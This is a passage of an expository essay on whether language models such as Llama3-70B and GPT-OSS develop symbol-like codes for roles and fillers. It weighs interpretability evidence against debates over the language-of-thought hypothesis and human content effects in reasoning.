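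The codes for A and B in Llama3-70B also contain some information about the tokens, but this need not matter, because a code could have a fixed part for the role and a varying part for the token, and later layers might use only the fixed part. Li and Webb's swap tests this, because it leaves the token's own contribution in place. In networks trained on varied data, the swap changed the answer every time, so the fixed part was enough to change it. Yang and colleagues copied the whole output of each head, so their experiment does not separate the two parts.

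The objection to the last premise is that an intervention can show a code is usable without showing it is general. The codes that researchers copy between inputs usually come from familiar items, and later layers may not be able to use an unfamiliar code. For instance, Lepori and colleagues' vision Transformer could not compare objects by a random colour code.

McCoy and colleagues point out a further limitation of the tensor products they fitted to networks. A good fit shows that the fitted version contains everything in the network's vector, but the fitted version may also contain information that the vector lacks. If a network stored only each letter's distance from the left, a scheme that also recorded the distance from the right would fit just as well. A fit therefore can't identify exactly which variables a network has, but it can still show that roles and fillers combine systematically.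 When McCoy and colleagues tried the method on models whose structure they knew, it extended to withheld pairings only if the model combined roles with fillers.

The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that language models have codes for roles that work across many familiar tokens, and that they use these codes in the tasks researchers have examined. It does not show that the codes would work for wholly new tokens, and these experiments hardly test recombination.

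### Do people meet the standard?

The following two arguments have the same form:

- All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers.
- All flowers need water. Dogs need water. So dogs are flowers.

Both arguments are invalid, but the first is much easier to accept because its conclusion is true. Psychologists call this a *content effect*. Griffiths and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge of the world interferes with judgements of validity in both people and language models. A system that replaced *flowers*, *roses* and *dogs* with variables would treat the two arguments alike. Yang and colleagues suggest that leaky codes may explain content effects in language models, and that the human brain may process symbols in a similarly approximate way.

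Content effects are awkward for the *language-of-thought hypothesis*, which holds that at least some thoughts consist of symbols combined much as words combine in a sentence. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) defend the hypothesis in *The best game in town* with evidence from perception, infants, animals and automatic judgements. Lupyan (2023) replies in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that the hypothesis is a better description of how people should think than of how they do think. Lupyan argues that if logical operators such as "not" and "or" underlay much of perception and reasoning, people would not find rule-based reasoning so difficult.

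Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, accept that people make systematic errors and that logic is hard to teach to undergraduates. They attribute many of these errors to how the mind stores and updates beliefs, not to the format of the beliefs. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, quote a stronger claim from earlier work by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, that a mind can have a rule built into it even if errors interfere so often that the rule describes only a small percentage of what the mind tends to do.

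If people can make errors despite having a rule, a network's errors cannot show that it lacks one. Griffiths and colleagues make a similar point about long inputs. People struggle with sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", and one explanation is that their memory is limited, not that they lack the grammatical rule. Some of the networks' failures on long sequences may have a similar cause.

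The brain may not contain discrete symbols. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) argues that neuroscience rules out the classical version of the hypothesis, in which the mind processes digital symbols as a computer does. Piccinini accepts that some brain states are like language, with parts that work as subjects and predicates, but argues that neurons encode them nondigitally and that the brain's processing of them depends on much more than their syntax. If so, a network that does not fully separate a variable from its fillers may be no worse than a person in this respect.

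Perfect invariance is an unreasonable standard for networks if it would also imply that people have no variables. Requiring extension to new items is more reasonable, because people can do this with simple rules, as Marcus's tests of adults and infants showed. People also learn language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words, whereas large language models need trillions. A fair standard would therefore tolerate some departures from invariance but still require success with new items.

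### Rival readings of the same evidence

Yang and colleagues conclude that their results support Fodor and Pylyshyn, because networks seem to reason abstractly by developing symbols of their own. They also see the results as evidence against the claim that symbols must be innate, because Llama3-70B acquired its mechanisms through training.

How far the results vindicate symbols depends on what a symbol has to be. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list six properties of a language of thought and argue that they tend to occur together:

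- discrete parts
- roles that are independent of their fillers
- predicates that apply to arguments, as in "John smokes"
- logical operators
- automatic use in inference
- abstract content

Their claim is about minds, and some of the evidence comes from comparing people with computer models. In one experiment, people learned made-up concepts such as *wudsy*, which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. The models that matched their learning best had a full set of logical connectives and quantifiers built in. In another experiment, French adults, French kindergartners and Himba adults without formal schooling had to find the odd shape in a group. A model that listed geometric properties as symbols matched people better than deep networks did.

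Quilty-Dunn and colleagues did not claim that networks would never match such data. Two years later, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* reported that language models fitted human learning of logical rules better than symbolic models with built-in logic did. This weakens one part of their case, but much of the rest concerns visual memory and the reasoning of infants and animals.

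Quilty-Dunn and colleagues might not accept the symbols found in networks as a language of thought either. They hold that a tensor product does not preserve the identity of its elements, so it has neither discrete parts nor independent roles and fillers. By that standard, the close fit between tensor products and GPT-OSS would be evidence against a language of thought in the model.

In their reply to critics, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues add that a network could have all six properties without having a language of thought. If some deeper mechanism makes the properties occur together in minds, a network might have the properties but lack the mechanism. They say they don't know whether the properties define a language of thought or are only symptoms of one, so finding all six in a network would not yet settle whether it thinks in symbols.

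The case against innate symbols is clearer but more limited. Llama3-70B shows that symbol-like codes can be learned, but not that people acquire them this way, since people have far less language to learn from. McCoy and colleagues add that the codes may emerge only when the training data comes from symbolic systems, such as languages and computer code. The language-of-thought hypothesis also does not depend on innateness. Fodor thought that the basic concepts were innate, but Quilty-Dunn and colleagues allow for learned ones.

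Griffiths and colleagues (preprint 2025, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026) argue that symbolic systems such as logic or grammar may describe the problem a mind has to solve without being part of the mechanism that solves it. They use a distinction made by the vision scientist David Marr, in which aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers and muscles explain how. Language models learn from text, code and mathematics, so their behaviour comes to resemble symbol processing, whatever their internal mechanism. In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell (2023) take a similar view of people, whose thinking they regard as non-symbolic. They see symbols mainly as tools for communication, which people also use to describe and guide their own thinking.

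This reading explains the behaviour well, but it gives no particular reason to expect separate codes for roles and fillers that researchers can swap. Griffiths and colleagues allow that a closer look inside networks could still reveal symbols. McCoy, who co-wrote that paper, and three other colleagues argue in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that symbols matter in the networks' internal processing too.

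McCoy and colleagues prefer *limitivism*, which Smolensky proposed in 1988. On this view, networks approach symbol systems in some limit, such as unlimited training, size or numerical precision, but in practice contain symbols only approximately. McCoy and colleagues do not say which limit matters. They reject two established positions, one that the success of networks allows theories of thought to eliminate symbols, and the other that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one exactly.

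Their evidence is that edits to GPT-OSS usually but not always worked, and that the fitted vectors were easier to turn back into sentences than the model's own. Both results have other possible explanations. An edit could fail because the model's symbols are imprecise, or because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted them badly. The model's own vectors presumably also contain information for predicting the next word, which could make a sentence harder to reconstruct even if the symbols were exact. McCoy and colleagues suggest that approximate symbols could help a network combine strict rules with statistical knowledge.

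Gottlieb and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that language models, if they think at all, only associate one thought with another and never infer. They hold that only certain non-rational interventions can change an association, and that the same is true of the steps a language model takes from one thought to the next. But on one account of inference that they discuss, a mind infers when it follows a rule with a variable, such as "if F(X), then G(X)", which applies because of a thought's structure, whatever X is. If the codes in Llama3-70B play the part of X, they are some evidence that the model can infer in this sense.

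The ABA puzzles are also hard to explain by association alone. Replacing the ABA examples in a prompt with ABB examples changes the model's answer without changing its weights. Gottlieb and colleagues could say that the new prompt triggers a different association, but because the tokens are arbitrary, that association would have to link patterns rather than particular tokens. It is unclear how such an association would differ from a rule with variables.
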